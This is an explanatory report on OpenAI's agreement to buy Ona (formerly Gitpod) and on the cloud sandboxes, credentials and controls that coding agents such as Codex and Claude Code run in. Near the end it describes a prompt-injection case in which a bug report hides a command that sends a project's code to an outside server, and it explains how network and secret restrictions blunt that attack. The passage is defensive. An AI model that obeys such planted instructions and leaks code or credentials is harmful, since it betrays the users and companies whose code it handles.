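# OpenAI's acquisition of Ona and the cloud infrastructure for Codex agents

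## How coding agents run, and who the companies are

On 11 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an agreement to buy Ona, a German startup that runs software agents in secure cloud environments. The agreement needed regulatory approval, and Ona told its customers that the two companies would stay separate until the deal closed. After that, Ona's team was to join the OpenAI team that builds Codex, a coding agent.

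A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results until a task is done. It needs a computer to work on. Ona's business was supplying that computer and controls over what an agent can access from it.

OpenAI develops the GPT family of models and sells access to them through ChatGPT and directly to programmers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, uses the name Codex for several products: a program for the terminal, an extension for the VS Code editor, and Codex Cloud, which runs tasks on remote machines that OpenAI manages. In June 2026 OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users, some of whom used it for research and analysis rather than programming.

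Ona's legal name is Gitpod GmbH, as Tech Times noted in *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Run Codex Coding Agents for Hours* (2026). The company first gave human developers ready-made workspaces on remote servers, and later ran agents in the same kind of workspace. Customers could run these environments inside their own cloud accounts, which is important to the banks and drug companies among them.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, is the main rival of Codex and shares its basic design. People use Claude Code from a terminal, a desktop app, a code editor, a browser or Slack.

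### The agent loop

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The software that connects it to a computer is called the harness. Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as a scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts and control flow. The computer that holds the files and runs the commands, whether real or virtual, is called the execution environment.

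Bolin describes how these parts work together in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the current folder and the agent's permissions, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If the model returns a tool call, the harness has the command run, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

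Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example. A user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (A test is a short piece of code that checks whether another piece works correctly.) The model has only this request to go on, so it first outputs a call to run "npm test", the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The environment runs the command, three tests fail, and the harness passes the error output back to the model. On the second pass, the model outputs calls to read auth.ts and its test file, and the text of both is added to the prompt. On the third, it outputs an edit to auth.ts and a command to run the tests again. All three now pass. The model then tells the user that it has fixed the bug, and the loop stops because that reply contains no tool call.

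Developers can also set limits in the harness, such as capping the number of passes or blocking particular tools. In this example, a cap of two passes would have stopped the agent before it changed anything. When the harness refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as the call's result, and the model typically tries another way or reports that it cannot continue.

Larger tasks repeat the same loop many more times. Refactoring a module can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says a single request could lead to hundreds. Each tool call makes the prompt longer because Codex, as he described it in January 2026, sent the whole history with every call to the model instead of relying on OpenAI's servers to store it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and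 continues.

A task's progress is therefore stored in two places. The harness holds the record of what the agent has done and seen, while the environment holds the edited files, installed packages and anything else the commands produced. The agent needs both to resume the task later.

The harness and the environment need not be on the same machine. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a guide for developers who build on the Codex harness, describes the harness running on OpenAI's servers while the environment can be a laptop, a container or a remote sandbox. Anthropic likewise says that the loop is the same wherever people use Claude Code, and that only the place where code executes changes. This separation lets one company supply the model and the harness while another supplies the computer.

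### From the laptop to a remote machine

The simplest place to run commands is the developer's own laptop. The code is there already, the packages work, and the developer has logged in to whatever the project needs. An agent started there can use all of it. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could.

That reach is convenient but risky, since a mistaken command can delete files unrelated to the task. Codex therefore runs its commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the agent can access. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user before it acts. In the version Bolin described, the sandbox covered only the shell tool that came with Codex, and tools the user connected from elsewhere had to enforce their own limits.

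Laptops also go to sleep. In April, OpenAI warned users in *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026) that Codex may stop working when the computer sleeps, and pointed them to a setting that keeps it awake. Controlling the agent from a phone does not solve this. Anthropic released a feature that lets people follow and steer a Claude Code session from another device, but the session still runs on the original computer and ends after roughly ten minutes offline, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Code sessions now accessible from any device*. These interruptions matter mainly for work that runs for hours or days rather than minutes. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it saw the most valuable uses of Codex heading toward that kind of long-running work.

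An agent running on a remote machine can keep working after the user closes their laptop. In a Claude Code cloud session, the user can also check on the agent or redirect it from any device. But a new server doesn't have the project's code or tools. Running "npm test" on it fails immediately because auth.ts, the test runner and the packages the code depends on are all missing.

Somebody has to supply these things. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* shows how one provider went about it as of July 2026:

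- **Code.** The session starts from a fresh copy of the project's repository, the shared store of its code. Whatever the developer has committed there is available. Files and personal settings that exist only on the laptop are missing.
- **Dependencies.** The machine comes with common programming tools. A setup script, which runs before the agent starts, installs the rest.
- **Credentials.** API tokens stored on the laptop do not carry over, and neither do company logins that require a browser. At that date the service had no dedicated store for secrets, and Anthropic told users to keep keys out of the environment's settings because anyone using the environment could read them.
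- **Network access.** By default the machine can reach an approved list of sites, chiefly package registries, GitHub and the services of cloud providers. Users can widen the list, write their own or cut access off altogether.

These provisions are usually enough for a self-contained project. But if the failing test checks logins against a user database inside a company's own network, a server that Anthropic or OpenAI runs cannot reach that database unless the company opens a path to it. The company can instead put the environment inside its network and let the harness send commands there. OpenAI now tells developers to supply their own sandbox when they need a private network, their own machines or their own software image. Ona had built its product around this arrangement before OpenAI agreed to buy it.

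### Containers, virtual machines and credentials

Engineers can build a sandbox in several ways. One is a container, which packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. All the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, the kernel, so they start quickly and cost little. But a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container break into the others. Codex Cloud ran its tasks in containers that OpenAI managed, at least as of March 2026.

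A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical machine among several virtual machines, and a program that escapes its own operating system must still get past the hypervisor. Each Claude Code cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine. Virtual machines also work on desktop computers. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the loop runs directly on the user's device, but shell commands and any code the model writes run only inside a Linux virtual machine on that device.

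Containers and virtual machines separate programs that share hardware. A private cloud network is a section of a cloud provider's network that is reserved for one customer and that outside machines cannot reach unless the customer allows it. Companies that rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google commonly keep their databases and internal services in one. An agent whose container or virtual machine is in the same network can use those services without the company exposing them to the internet, if the network's rules permit the connection.

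The agent still needs a credential, meaning a key, password or token, to prove what it may use. The developer's own credential would let the agent do everything the developer can. A scoped credential permits only the actions a task needs. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the virtual machine holds a scoped credential for GitHub, the service where many teams keep their code. A proxy outside the machine checks that credential and substitutes the developer's real token. It also accepts new code only on the branch, or working copy, that the session is using. Because the real token is never on the machine, an agent that goes wrong or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file cannot leak it. The agent can still do damage within its scope, for instance by filling that branch with bad code.

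OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a customer-supplied environment uses a key to connect to OpenAI's harness. Code that the agent writes can read this key, but OpenAI accepts the exposure because the key can only be used to connect environments. The customer's main key, which can be used to start sessions and pay for the model, stays outside the sandbox.

### Disposable and persistent environments

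Some environments exist for one task. The provider creates a clean machine, the agent does its work, and the provider deletes the machine. Only what the agent sent elsewhere survives, typically code it pushed to the repository. This suits the repair of auth.ts well because the whole result is a change to one file. The next task also starts from a known state, since any stray process or corrupted package is deleted with the machine.

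A temporary machine is less suited to a two-day job. Halfway through moving a large program to a new framework, an agent may have hundreds of partly converted files, a test database full of sample records and the output of a long build. If the machine is deleted overnight, the agent has to recreate all of this before continuing. A persistent environment keeps its files and state beyond a single session, so the agent can stop, wait for a person to review the work, and continue from the same point.

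Saving an agent's conversation does not save its environment. When a developer resumes a session through Anthropic's software kit, the harness restores the record of which files the agent read and what it did. If the environment is gone, that record describes edits to files that no longer exist. There are compromises between the two kinds of environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* lists snapshots, which are saved copies of an environment's state from which a later one can start, among the features of a sandbox. OpenAI's glossary for Codex, as it stood in June 2026, also included a "container cache", a saved state that Codex Cloud reused to make later tasks start faster. Such a cache does not guarantee that unfinished work will still be there.

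With a persistent environment, someone must pay for the storage and decide when to shut the machine down. Old files and credentials also accumulate, and any agent that later works in the same environment can read them. For this reason, OpenAI advises customers who supply their own environments to isolate them by user or workload.

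## From Gitpod to Ona, 2020 to June 2026

Ona began as Gitpod, a company from Kiel in northern Germany. Sven Efftinge, Moritz Eysholdt and Jan Köhnlein founded it after building developer tools together for more than ten years. Johannes Landgraf, the chief executive who later agreed the sale to OpenAI, had just joined as chief commercial officer when an investor presented the team in Speedinvest's *Ready-to-Code* (2020). By November 2022 he was running the company and had the title of co-founder. Christian Weichel, the chief technology officer, also had that title by 2024.

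Gitpod's product is probably a little older than the company. SiliconANGLE's *Automated development environment startup Gitpod raises $13M* (2021) puts the launch in 2018, and its *Open-source developer platform startup Gitpod raises $25M* (2022) gives 2019 as the founding year.

### Setting up a developer's machine

Before a programmer can change software, her computer needs the right version of the programming language, the packages the code depends on and often a database to test against. In 2020 most developers installed these by hand and kept track of the settings themselves. If a team moved to a newer version of JavaScript's tools, everyone had to repeat the upgrade, and anyone who forgot could see tests fail that passed for colleagues. Gitpod said its customers estimated that they lost up to five hours per engineer per week to broken setups. The complaint was common, though the figure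 comes from a vendor.

Gitpod addressed this by keeping the workspace description in the repository with the code. A team listed the tools the project needed and the commands that prepared it, and Gitpod built the same workspace for anyone who opened the project. Changes to the setup went through version control like any other edit, and Gitpod applied them when it built the next workspace.

Downloading packages and compiling a large project can take a long time, so Gitpod did that work in advance. It called the results prebuilds and, in its press release *Gitpod Raises $3M USD Seed Funding, Announces Native Integration with GitLab* (2020), said it had invented them. A developer could start a workspace from a project's page on GitHub, or from a menu in GitLab, a GitHub competitor, and get a Linux container with the code and packages already in place. The developer worked in a browser-based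 editor, closed the workspace when the task was done, and opened a new one for the next task.

Gitpod's first editor was Theia, an open-source program that its founders had helped create. In April 2021 Gitpod made Microsoft's VS Code the default. A year later, according to VentureBeat's *Gitpod looks to advance cloud developer environments* (2022), it had stopped contributing to Theia and no longer favored any particular editor. Customers could connect VS Code or one of the JetBrains editors from their own desktops. From then on, Gitpod mainly sold the machines that these editors connected to, so its later move to agents was a smaller change than the new name suggests.

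### Funding and users

The founders funded Gitpod themselves until October 2020, when Speedinvest led a $3 million seed round. Gitpod then had 250,000 registered developers. The venture firm General Catalyst led a $13 million round in April 2021, when Gitpod had 350,000. Efftinge and Landgraf (2021), in *Next Chapter for Gitpod*, wrote that they had not planned to raise money again but reconsidered after hearing from General Catalyst's Steve Herrod, who had spent the previous night using Gitpod to automate his Python setup. Tom Preston-Werner, a founder and former chief executive of GitHub, led a $25 million round in November 2022, by which time Gitpod counted 750,000 developers. The three rounds totaled $41 million.

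The user count reached 1.5 million in 2024 and 2 million in September 2025. But when Gitpod reported 1.5 million users, it also reported thousands of environments a day, which suggests that fewer than 1% of users opened one on a typical day.

Most developers kept working on their laptops. Efftinge and Landgraf had predicted in 2021 that short-lived cloud workspaces would be as common as automated testing and release systems by 2023. But in November 2022, Landgraf wrote in *The future of writing software happens in Cloud Development Environments (CDEs)* that the writing of software had never left local computers. Many people had tried Gitpod's cloud workspaces, and the smaller number of large companies that paid for them became its main business.

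### Why Gitpod gave up Kubernetes

For its first six years, Gitpod ran its workspaces on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across servers and replaces containers that fail. Each workspace was a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules, and several pods shared a server. Kubernetes was the obvious choice for a company that wanted to start thousands of containers on demand, and Google and Amazon both sell managed versions of it.

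In late 2024 Weichel and a staff engineer, Alejandro de Brito Fontes, explained why they had abandoned Kubernetes, as InfoQ's *Gitpod Flex* (2024) reported. Their post, Ona's *We are leaving Kubernetes*, contrasts ordinary web applications with development workspaces. An operator who runs a web shop on Kubernetes knows what each copy of the program does and can tolerate losing one, because another copy will serve the next customer. A development workspace holds a person's unfinished work, and that person may run any command in it at any time.

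Processor time was the first resource to cause trouble. A developer uses very little of it while reading or typing, then suddenly needs a great deal when starting a build. When several workspaces shared a server, one person's build made another person's terminal lag. Gitpod wrote software that adjusted each workspace's share second by second, but the software could detect a shortage only after it had begun. Giving some programs within a workspace priority did not help much either. Raising the priority of VS Code's server also raised the priority of any compiler started from a VS Code terminal, and a busy compiler could starve the server of processor time until the editor disconnected.

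Memory is harder to share, because slowing a program down doesn't free the memory it has been given. Giving every workspace a fixed amount was safe but wasteful, since memory is among the more expensive cloud resources and most workspaces didn't use their full allotment. Gitpod therefore wanted to promise workspaces more memory in total than a server had. Until Kubernetes supported swap space, which moves idle data from memory to disk, reclaiming memory meant killing a user's running program. Swap worked well, and by the engineers' account the problem had eased before Gitpod left Kubernetes.

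Workspaces also interfered with each other through disk use. Gitpod backed up each workspace's files and restored them later. A large backup or restore could use so much of the server's disk bandwidth that neighboring workspaces stopped functioning. The engineers set a fixed cap on each workspace's disk bandwidth, which protected its neighbors, but that bandwidth also largely determined how quickly a workspace could start.

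Most of what Gitpod tried did little to shorten startup time. A workspace's image, the packaged set of tools a developer needs, could exceed 10 gigabytes, and a server had to download and unpack it before anyone could work. Keeping finished workspaces on standby would have removed the wait but was too expensive. Gitpod instead launched empty placeholder pods as demand rose, so that servers would be available before developers asked for them. Sharing cached files between workspaces on the same server also sped up startup less than the team had expected.

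The most intricate work was isolating workspaces. Developers expect to install system packages and run Docker, a common tool for building and starting containers. Both normally require root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine. In an ordinary container, root is the same account as root on the server, so a developer who broke out of the container would control everyone's workspace. Weichel and Crequy (2020) recalled in *Rootless Containers in Gitpod* that the service had started without root access, package installation or Docker.

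Gitpod's engineers worked around this with a Linux feature called user namespaces, which maps root inside the container to an unprivileged account outside it. A developer can then act as root in her workspace but has only an ordinary user's privileges on the server. Many programs break without real root privileges, so Gitpod had to translate the ownership of every file between the two sets of accounts, intercept certain requests to the operating system, build a second private network inside each container and alter the instructions that Docker issued. The feature reached all users in April 2021. After that, the engineers had to keep these workarounds functioning through each new release of Kubernetes.

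Gitpod also used Firecracker and two similar programs to try micro-virtual machines, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. These isolated workspaces better and set clearer limits on the resources each one could use, but they made cost a larger concern, and Gitpod did not adopt them as its main system.

The post came from a company that was launching a replacement, and it contains no before-and-after measurements of startup time, failures or cost. It is still more persuasive than most such posts because the engineers describe at length which of their own fixes failed, and because their conclusion is narrow. They still recommend Kubernetes for ordinary applications, and they say that a secure development platform can be built on it but that doing so adds significant complexity. Customers who ran Gitpod on their own Kubernetes clusters had to handle some of that complexity,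 and their difficulties created a heavy support load for the company.

### What replaced it

Gitpod started work on a new system in January 2024 and released it that October as Gitpod Flex. The engineers dropped most of Kubernetes but kept one central idea, that a user describes the state she wants and software works continuously to bring it about. Flex used the Dev Container format, an existing standard for describing a workspace in a file, and could run environments on a desktop computer as well as in the cloud.

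Flex was also much easier for customers to install in their own cloud accounts, and this change mattered most to what Ona later became. Gitpod said a customer could deploy Flex in under three minutes. Ona's later documentation allows 30 to 60 minutes for setup on Amazon's or Google's cloud, which is still short for software that runs inside a bank's network. The earlier figure probably left out some of the networking and permissions that a large company has to arrange.

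On Amazon's cloud, each environment became an EC2 instance, Amazon's name for a rented virtual machine, according to Ona's description in June 2026. Gitpod's software no longer has to ration processor time among environments, and developers can have real root access because each environment has its own operating system. The drawback is the cost of idle virtual machines, which keep memory that other environments could have used on a shared server. When the environment runs in the customer's account, the customer pays that cost.

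### From editors to agents

In September 2025 Gitpod renamed itself Ona. InfoQ's *Gitpod Rebrands to Ona* (2025) described the change as a shift from a product centered on the editor to one centered on AI agents. In its announcement, Ona (2025) argued that agents would define the next era of programming as editors had defined the last, because programmers would spend less time typing and more time deciding what to build and reviewing the result. In a newsletter a few days later, Ona (2025) described the new way of working as directing several agents at once.

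The argument depends on agents being good enough to hand work to, and Ona cited its own engineering as evidence that they were. In the last week of August 2025, its agent co-authored 60% of the changes its engineers merged into the main version of the product and contributed 72% of the merged lines. Ona also said its customers reported four times their earlier throughput.

These numbers show that Ona's engineers used the agent heavily, but they are weaker evidence of how much it helped. The first two cover a single week at a company with good reason to use its own product, and a person may have written most of a "co-authored" change. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. Ona did not explain how customers had arrived at the fourfold figure.

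Gitpod had a better reason to make the turn, because a cloud workspace for a person is nearly the same thing as an execution environment for an agent. The company had spent years isolating developers who might run any command, which prepared it to isolate agents too. A workspace that software can create without human help is even more useful to an agent than to a developer, because the agent has no laptop to use instead. Landgraf later wrote in Ona's announcement of the sale that AI had turned the company's founding belief about cloud workspaces "into a requirement".

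One customer's experience fits this account. The customer brought in Ona to give thousands of outside developers a cloud workspace, then moved on to agents, which became "a much bigger thing than we were expecting". Ona chose the quotation and did not name the customer.

The renamed product had three parts. Ona Environments were the workspaces. Ona Agents did the programming. Users could instruct them in a conversation, take over in VS Code or a desktop editor, or save useful instructions as a command for colleagues. Ona Guardrails were the controls on both for companies with strict security rules.

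### What runs in the customer's cloud

Ona divided its platform into a management plane and runners. The management plane, which Ona hosted, handled sign-in, organization settings, the dashboard and the rules that administrators set. Runners did everything that involved the customer's code. According to Ona's documentation as of May 2026, customers could use runners in Ona's cloud or, on the enterprise plan, put them in their own Amazon or Google cloud accounts, which gave them control of the environment where their code ran.

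On Amazon's cloud, a customer installed the runner from a template that created its parts automatically. The main part was an orchestrator, a program that started and stopped environments. A proxy directed traffic to the right environment, and an optional service exported performance data, according to Ona's *Networking*. Each runner served one Amazon account in one region, so an international company needed several.

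With this arrangement, the source code, repository credentials and environments stayed inside the customer's network. Ona's *AWS runners* recommends it to companies that need to keep and run their code there. The customer still depended on Ona, because the runner had to stay in contact with the management plane, where Ona held the accounts, settings and policies.

Even when the code stayed in the customer's network, prompts, including the contents of files the agent had read, still went to whichever company hosted the model. Customers could limit this exposure by using a model through their existing cloud provider, which already held much of their data.

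### One task, from request to reviewed change

Suppose a developer at a bank wants to fix the failing login tests in auth.ts, and the tests check passwords against a user database inside the bank's private network. The bank has an Ona runner in its AWS account. From her phone, she asks the agent to fix the tests.

Her request goes first to the management plane, which confirms her identity through the bank's sign-in system and checks whether the bank's policies let her start another environment. The management plane then coordinates with the bank's runner, which sets up the environment. According to Ona's *Runner infrastructure*, the runner creates an isolated virtual machine from the project's Dev Container file and copies the repository onto it with a credential the runner holds. When the environment starts, the runner also delivers any secrets the project needs. If the team has set up a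 prebuild, the slow installation work is already done.

The agent then works inside that environment. The model first outputs a call to run "npm test". Before the harness runs the command, the platform checks it against the bank's list of forbidden commands. According to Ona's *Command deny list*, an allowed command runs and a blocked one returns an error message. The pattern "shutdown" blocks only that exact command, while "shutdown*" also blocks "shutdown now".

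The tests now need the user database. The environment can reach it over the bank's network but still needs a credential. The bank could store a password in the environment, but Ona offered an alternative based on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one system confirm the identity of a user or program to another.

A script in the environment requests a token from Ona, a short signed statement that identifies the organization, project and environment, and who created that environment. The script passes the token to Amazon, which checks Ona's signature and compares the statement with rules the bank has written. If they match, Amazon returns temporary credentials for a role the bank has already defined, as Ona explains in its guide for Amazon customers. The bank might let that role read only the test database. The sample token that Ona published expires after an hour, so a copy left in a log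 file soon becomes useless.

The customer determines how tightly this limits an agent. By default, the token's subject, the part that access rules usually match, names only the organization and the project, so a rule that checks only the subject cannot distinguish between environments in the same project. To distinguish between developers, an administrator can add the creator's email address or identity number, according to Ona's *OpenID Connect (OIDC)*. If the bank gives the role more access than the task requires, a token that expires quickly will not remove the excess access.

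Once the agent can read the database, it finds out why the tests fail, edits auth.ts and runs them again until they pass. It then pushes the edit to a branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. The developer reads the changed lines. If something is wrong, she can ask the agent to revise it, or she can open the same environment, with its files and test database, in an editor and fix it herself. Someone at the bank approves the pull request, and the change becomes part of the program.

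### Automations and limits

A company can also have agents repeat a job without a developer asking each time. Ona called these jobs automations. Each one ran in its own environment, with no access to other automations or to the environments of human users. Ona says the platform logged every run's commands, file changes, pull requests and errors.

Work that nobody watches as it happens makes advance limits more important. Ona's limits ranged from housekeeping to security:

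- **Number of environments.** By default, one user could have 10 running at once and 50 in total, counting those that had stopped. Administrators could set either limit anywhere from 1 to 100, according to Ona's *Environment limits*.
- **Lifetime.** Administrators could choose a maximum age for environments, from one hour to one month, or set none. A stricter setting prevented people from restarting environments that broke the rule. Ona counted the age from the moment of creation, so an agent could not extend its time by staying busy.
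- **Approved projects.** A company could prevent ordinary members from starting an environment from any repository they liked and restrict them to projects that an administrator had set up. The aim, in Ona's *Project creation*, is that every environment uses a configuration somebody has vetted.
- **Forbidden programs.** Alongside the list of forbidden commands, Ona had a second mechanism that worked in the kernel of the operating system. It identified a program by its contents, so renaming the file did not make it acceptable.

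Administrators could use the lifetime limit to make environments disposable or persistent. A bank, for example, could delete environments after eight hours or keep an agent's half-finished migration for a month.

Control over what data could leave an environment was less complete. In June 2026, Ona's *Guardrails* still listed its tool to guard against confidential data leaving an environment as "coming soon". Without that tool, a customer with its own runner had to rely mainly on its own network rules to keep an agent from sending code elsewhere.

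### Audit logs

Ona's audit log recorded every operation that created, changed or deleted something on the platform, including environments, secrets, policies and agents. Each entry included the person or system responsible, the action, what it affected and the time. Only administrators and members with a special role could read the log, so ordinary members could not look up entries even for their own environments. Security teams could export the entries to their existing monitoring software.

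Ona's *Audit logs* lists the possible actors as human users, service accounts and several parts of the platform, such as runners and environments. Agents have no actor category and are listed among the things that can be acted on. To find out whether a person or an agent had made a change, an investigator at the bank would therefore need more than the actor's name, and would probably have to combine the log with the record of the agent's session. Automations have a separate log of commands and file changes, which makes this easier.

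### Whose models Ona used

Before the sale, Ona's own agent depended on Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, Ona said that the product it had been calling Ona Agent was its "Anthropic harness", meaning it was built to run Claude models. When Gitpod renamed itself Ona in September 2025, the company instructed customers in its setup guide to choose Claude Sonnet 4 or newer.

Ona advertised a choice of models through Amazon's Bedrock service, Google's Vertex AI or a private connection. For users of Ona Agent, this was mostly a choice of who hosted Claude. As of April 2026, Ona's *Google Vertex AI* lists one supported model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ona's *AWS Bedrock* describes a main integration for Claude models and a separate route for OpenAI's.

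Customers could also run other agents in the environments, including Claude Code, the terminal version of Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. By the summer of 2026, Ona supported the Codex harness as fully as its own. By July, after OpenAI announced the purchase, Ona's *Model access* put Codex first and offered custom connections to other providers only by exception.

When it announced its new name, Ona said that its agent had "quickly surpassed Claude Code" within its own engineering team, but it did not say by what measure. Since both products probably ran on Claude models, any advantage would have come from Ona's harness and environments, or from the engineers using a product they were building themselves. Ona's dependence on Claude models also became a risk once OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, agreed to buy it.

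### Customers and growth in 2026

By the time of the renaming, Ona was getting more of its revenue from large institutions. It said its recurring revenue from enterprise customers had quadrupled in a year and that it had signed a contract worth nearly eight figures. It described its customers as America's largest banks, leading European financial and pharmaceutical companies and Asia's top sovereign wealth funds. Kingland, one of the customers it named, had the top rating in CMMI, a scheme that grades how well organizations manage processes such as software development.

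Landgraf was a little more specific in June 2026, listing the oldest bank in the United States, one of Europe's largest pharmaceutical companies and one of Asia's largest sovereign wealth funds, though again without names. Institutions like these were natural buyers of a runner they could install themselves. Ona's *Capacity planning* describes a larger version of the runner that was available to customers with more than 5,000 environments, or more than 300 running at the same time.

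In the same post, Landgraf wrote that weekly agent sessions had grown 13-fold since the beginning of the year. He gave no starting figure, so sessions could have grown from 1,000 a week to 13,000, or from 100,000 to 1.3 million. He also did not define a session. If each run of an automation counts as one, a few customers who scheduled frequent jobs could account for much of the rise without many more people using the product.

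## How Codex ran work in the cloud before the deal

OpenAI's cloud service for running coding agents, Codex Cloud, was 13 months old when the company agreed to buy Ona. It suited short, self-contained changes to code on GitHub but was a poor fit for jobs that took days or needed access to a company's private systems.

### Codex from April 2025 to May 2026

OpenAI released the terminal version of Codex in April 2025 as a small open-source program that ran on the developer's own computer. The cloud agent followed on 16 May 2025 as a research preview in ChatGPT. A user typed a task and clicked "Code", and Codex worked on it in a container that already held the project's files. Tasks typically took 1 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). Users could run many tasks at once, but they could not correct the agent during a task.

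Users who only had a question about their code could click "Ask" instead. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI Codex* that this mode started faster because it needed a read-only copy of the repository rather than a full environment for running tests.

OpenAI's engineers mostly gave the new agent repetitive, well-defined jobs, such as renaming things and writing tests. But the company predicted that handing work to several background agents would become the usual way for engineers to produce good code.

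On 3 June 2025 OpenAI began letting users give the cloud agent internet access. By mid-September it had added an extension for code editors that let developers start a cloud task and later open the result to finish it by hand. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) also announced a much faster way of preparing containers. Codex became publicly available in October, according to ForkLog (2026).

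The most prominent additions of the following months ran on users' own computers. OpenAI released a desktop app for Macs on 2 February 2026 and for Windows on 4 March. The app let one person supervise several agents, and OpenAI promoted it for projects lasting hours, days or weeks. It could also run scheduled jobs, called Automations, but only while the user's computer was open. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026), the company was still developing cloud triggers that would remove this restriction.

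The phone preview of 14 May 2026 similarly depended on a machine that was running Codex, such as a laptop or a Mac mini left on at home. ChatGPT's iPhone app could already start cloud tasks. The preview let users connect to any such machine from their phones to approve commands and redirect the agent, while files and credentials stayed on the machine.

On the same day, OpenAI made Remote SSH generally available. SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer over a network, and the feature let the desktop app run Codex on a remote machine set up by the user's company. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) noted that many teams already had such machines, with approved software and credentials in place. Those teams could now run long Codex jobs inside the company network. Everyone else had to set up such a machine, keep a computer awake or use Codex Cloud.

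### What happened during a cloud task

Before a company could use Codex Cloud, an administrator had to connect ChatGPT to GitHub and choose which repositories it could access. Someone then saved a configuration for each repository, with its setup script, variables, secrets and network rules. Colleagues could share that configuration and start tasks from ChatGPT, from a code editor or by mentioning Codex in Slack.

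As of spring 2026, a task went through these steps:

1. Codex created a container on machines that OpenAI managed. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environments*, describes its starting image as Ubuntu Linux with tools for Python, JavaScript, Rust, Go and several other languages. OpenAI published the image, so developers could try a setup script on their own computers first.
2. Codex copied the repository into the container and checked out the branch the user had chosen. It reached GitHub with short-lived tokens that carried limited permissions.
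3. Codex installed the project's packages. If it found a standard package list, it ran the matching installer automatically, and the team's own setup script did the rest. Setup had full internet access.
4. Codex removed the secrets from the container and, unless the team had changed the default, cut off the internet.
5. The agent loop began, using whatever was already in the container.
6. Codex committed the changes inside the container and presented them for review, with terminal logs and test results. The user could ask for revisions, open a pull request on GitHub or copy the changes to a laptop.

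OpenAI (2025) described the sequence of setup, disconnection and agent work in a safety document at launch. Its instructions for the first Codex model also reflect that the container was meant to be short-lived. They required the model to wait for its commands to finish or stop them, commit its work and leave no uncommitted changes, because only committed code would count.

Each task had its own container, so a developer could start ten small repairs like the one to auth.ts without them interfering with each other. According to Vaughan, the developer could also submit the same task from the terminal with up to four independent attempts, and the service would select the best result.

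### Caching and the maintenance script

Preparing a fresh container for every task was slow, so OpenAI began saving prepared containers for reuse. In September 2025 it said this had cut the median completion time for new tasks and follow-up requests by 90%. Taken literally, this means preparation had taken up most of the time in a typical task, but OpenAI did not publish the underlying times.

According to Vaughan, the first task ran the full setup, and Codex saved the resulting container. When someone started another task soon afterward, Codex restored the saved copy and checked out the branch for the new task. By then the copy might be out of date, for example because a colleague had added a package that morning. A team could therefore write a shorter maintenance script that ran only on restored containers and brought them up to date. It might install the new package and rebuild any shared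 code, which usually takes much less time than installing everything again.

Codex kept a saved container for up to 12 hours, according to Vaughan's account of OpenAI's documentation. It discarded the container sooner and started over if the setup script, the maintenance script, a variable or a secret changed. The saved container held the result of the setup, so anything an earlier agent had built afterward might not be available to a new task.

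Some users saw little benefit from caching. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described an Elixir project whose setup took 13 minutes or longer, much of it spent building a table for a code-checking tool. Even with caching, a change of a few lines took about 15 minutes. The post does not establish why. The saved copy may have expired between tasks, or the developer may have repeatedly invalidated it by changing the script. The complaint does show how much time a slow setup could add when Codex had to repeat it for each small job.

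### Secrets and internet access

Codex Cloud stored two kinds of values. Ordinary environment variables, such as the name of a test server, stayed available throughout the task. Secrets were available only during setup, and Codex removed them before the agent phase, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A setup script could therefore use a password to download a company's private packages, and the agent could use the packages without having the password.

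The main danger of giving Codex internet access is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read as part of its work. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example. A user asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub. The bug report includes a command, supposedly to reproduce the error, that sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. If the agent has open internet access, it runs the command and leaks the code.

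Each of Codex Cloud's default restrictions would limit the damage. The command fails without an internet connection, and if a team has turned the connection on, the agent still has no stored passwords to send. It could still send source code, so OpenAI let teams restrict the connection further. A team could permit only a preset list of about 70 sites used for downloading software, add its own sites, or allow only the request types normally used for reading data. The attack in OpenAI's example would fail under the preset list, which omits the server it uses, and under the read-only setting, because the command uses a request type meant for sending data. In June 2025, Willison considered the combination of an offline default and a list of approved sites sensible.

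The protection for secrets depended on how a team wrote its setup script. In one of Vaughan's examples, the script passes a secret token to a command that configures npm, JavaScript's package installer. That command normally writes the token to a settings file. Removing the secret from the container's variables would not delete the file, so an agent might still be able to read the token.

The same rule made some legitimate work impossible. Suppose the tests for auth.ts log in to a database with a password. A password stored as a secret is gone by the time the agent runs the tests. If the team stores it as an ordinary variable instead, the tests can use it, but so can an agent following a malicious instruction. Codex Cloud's storage had no middle option like the temporary database credentials an Ona customer could issue while the agent was working.

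The agent also had to reach the database from OpenAI's machines, which it could not do if the database had no public address, even with internet access turned on. A public address might not be enough either. Vaughan describes Codex Cloud as sending outgoing traffic through a proxy for web requests, and most databases use other protocols.

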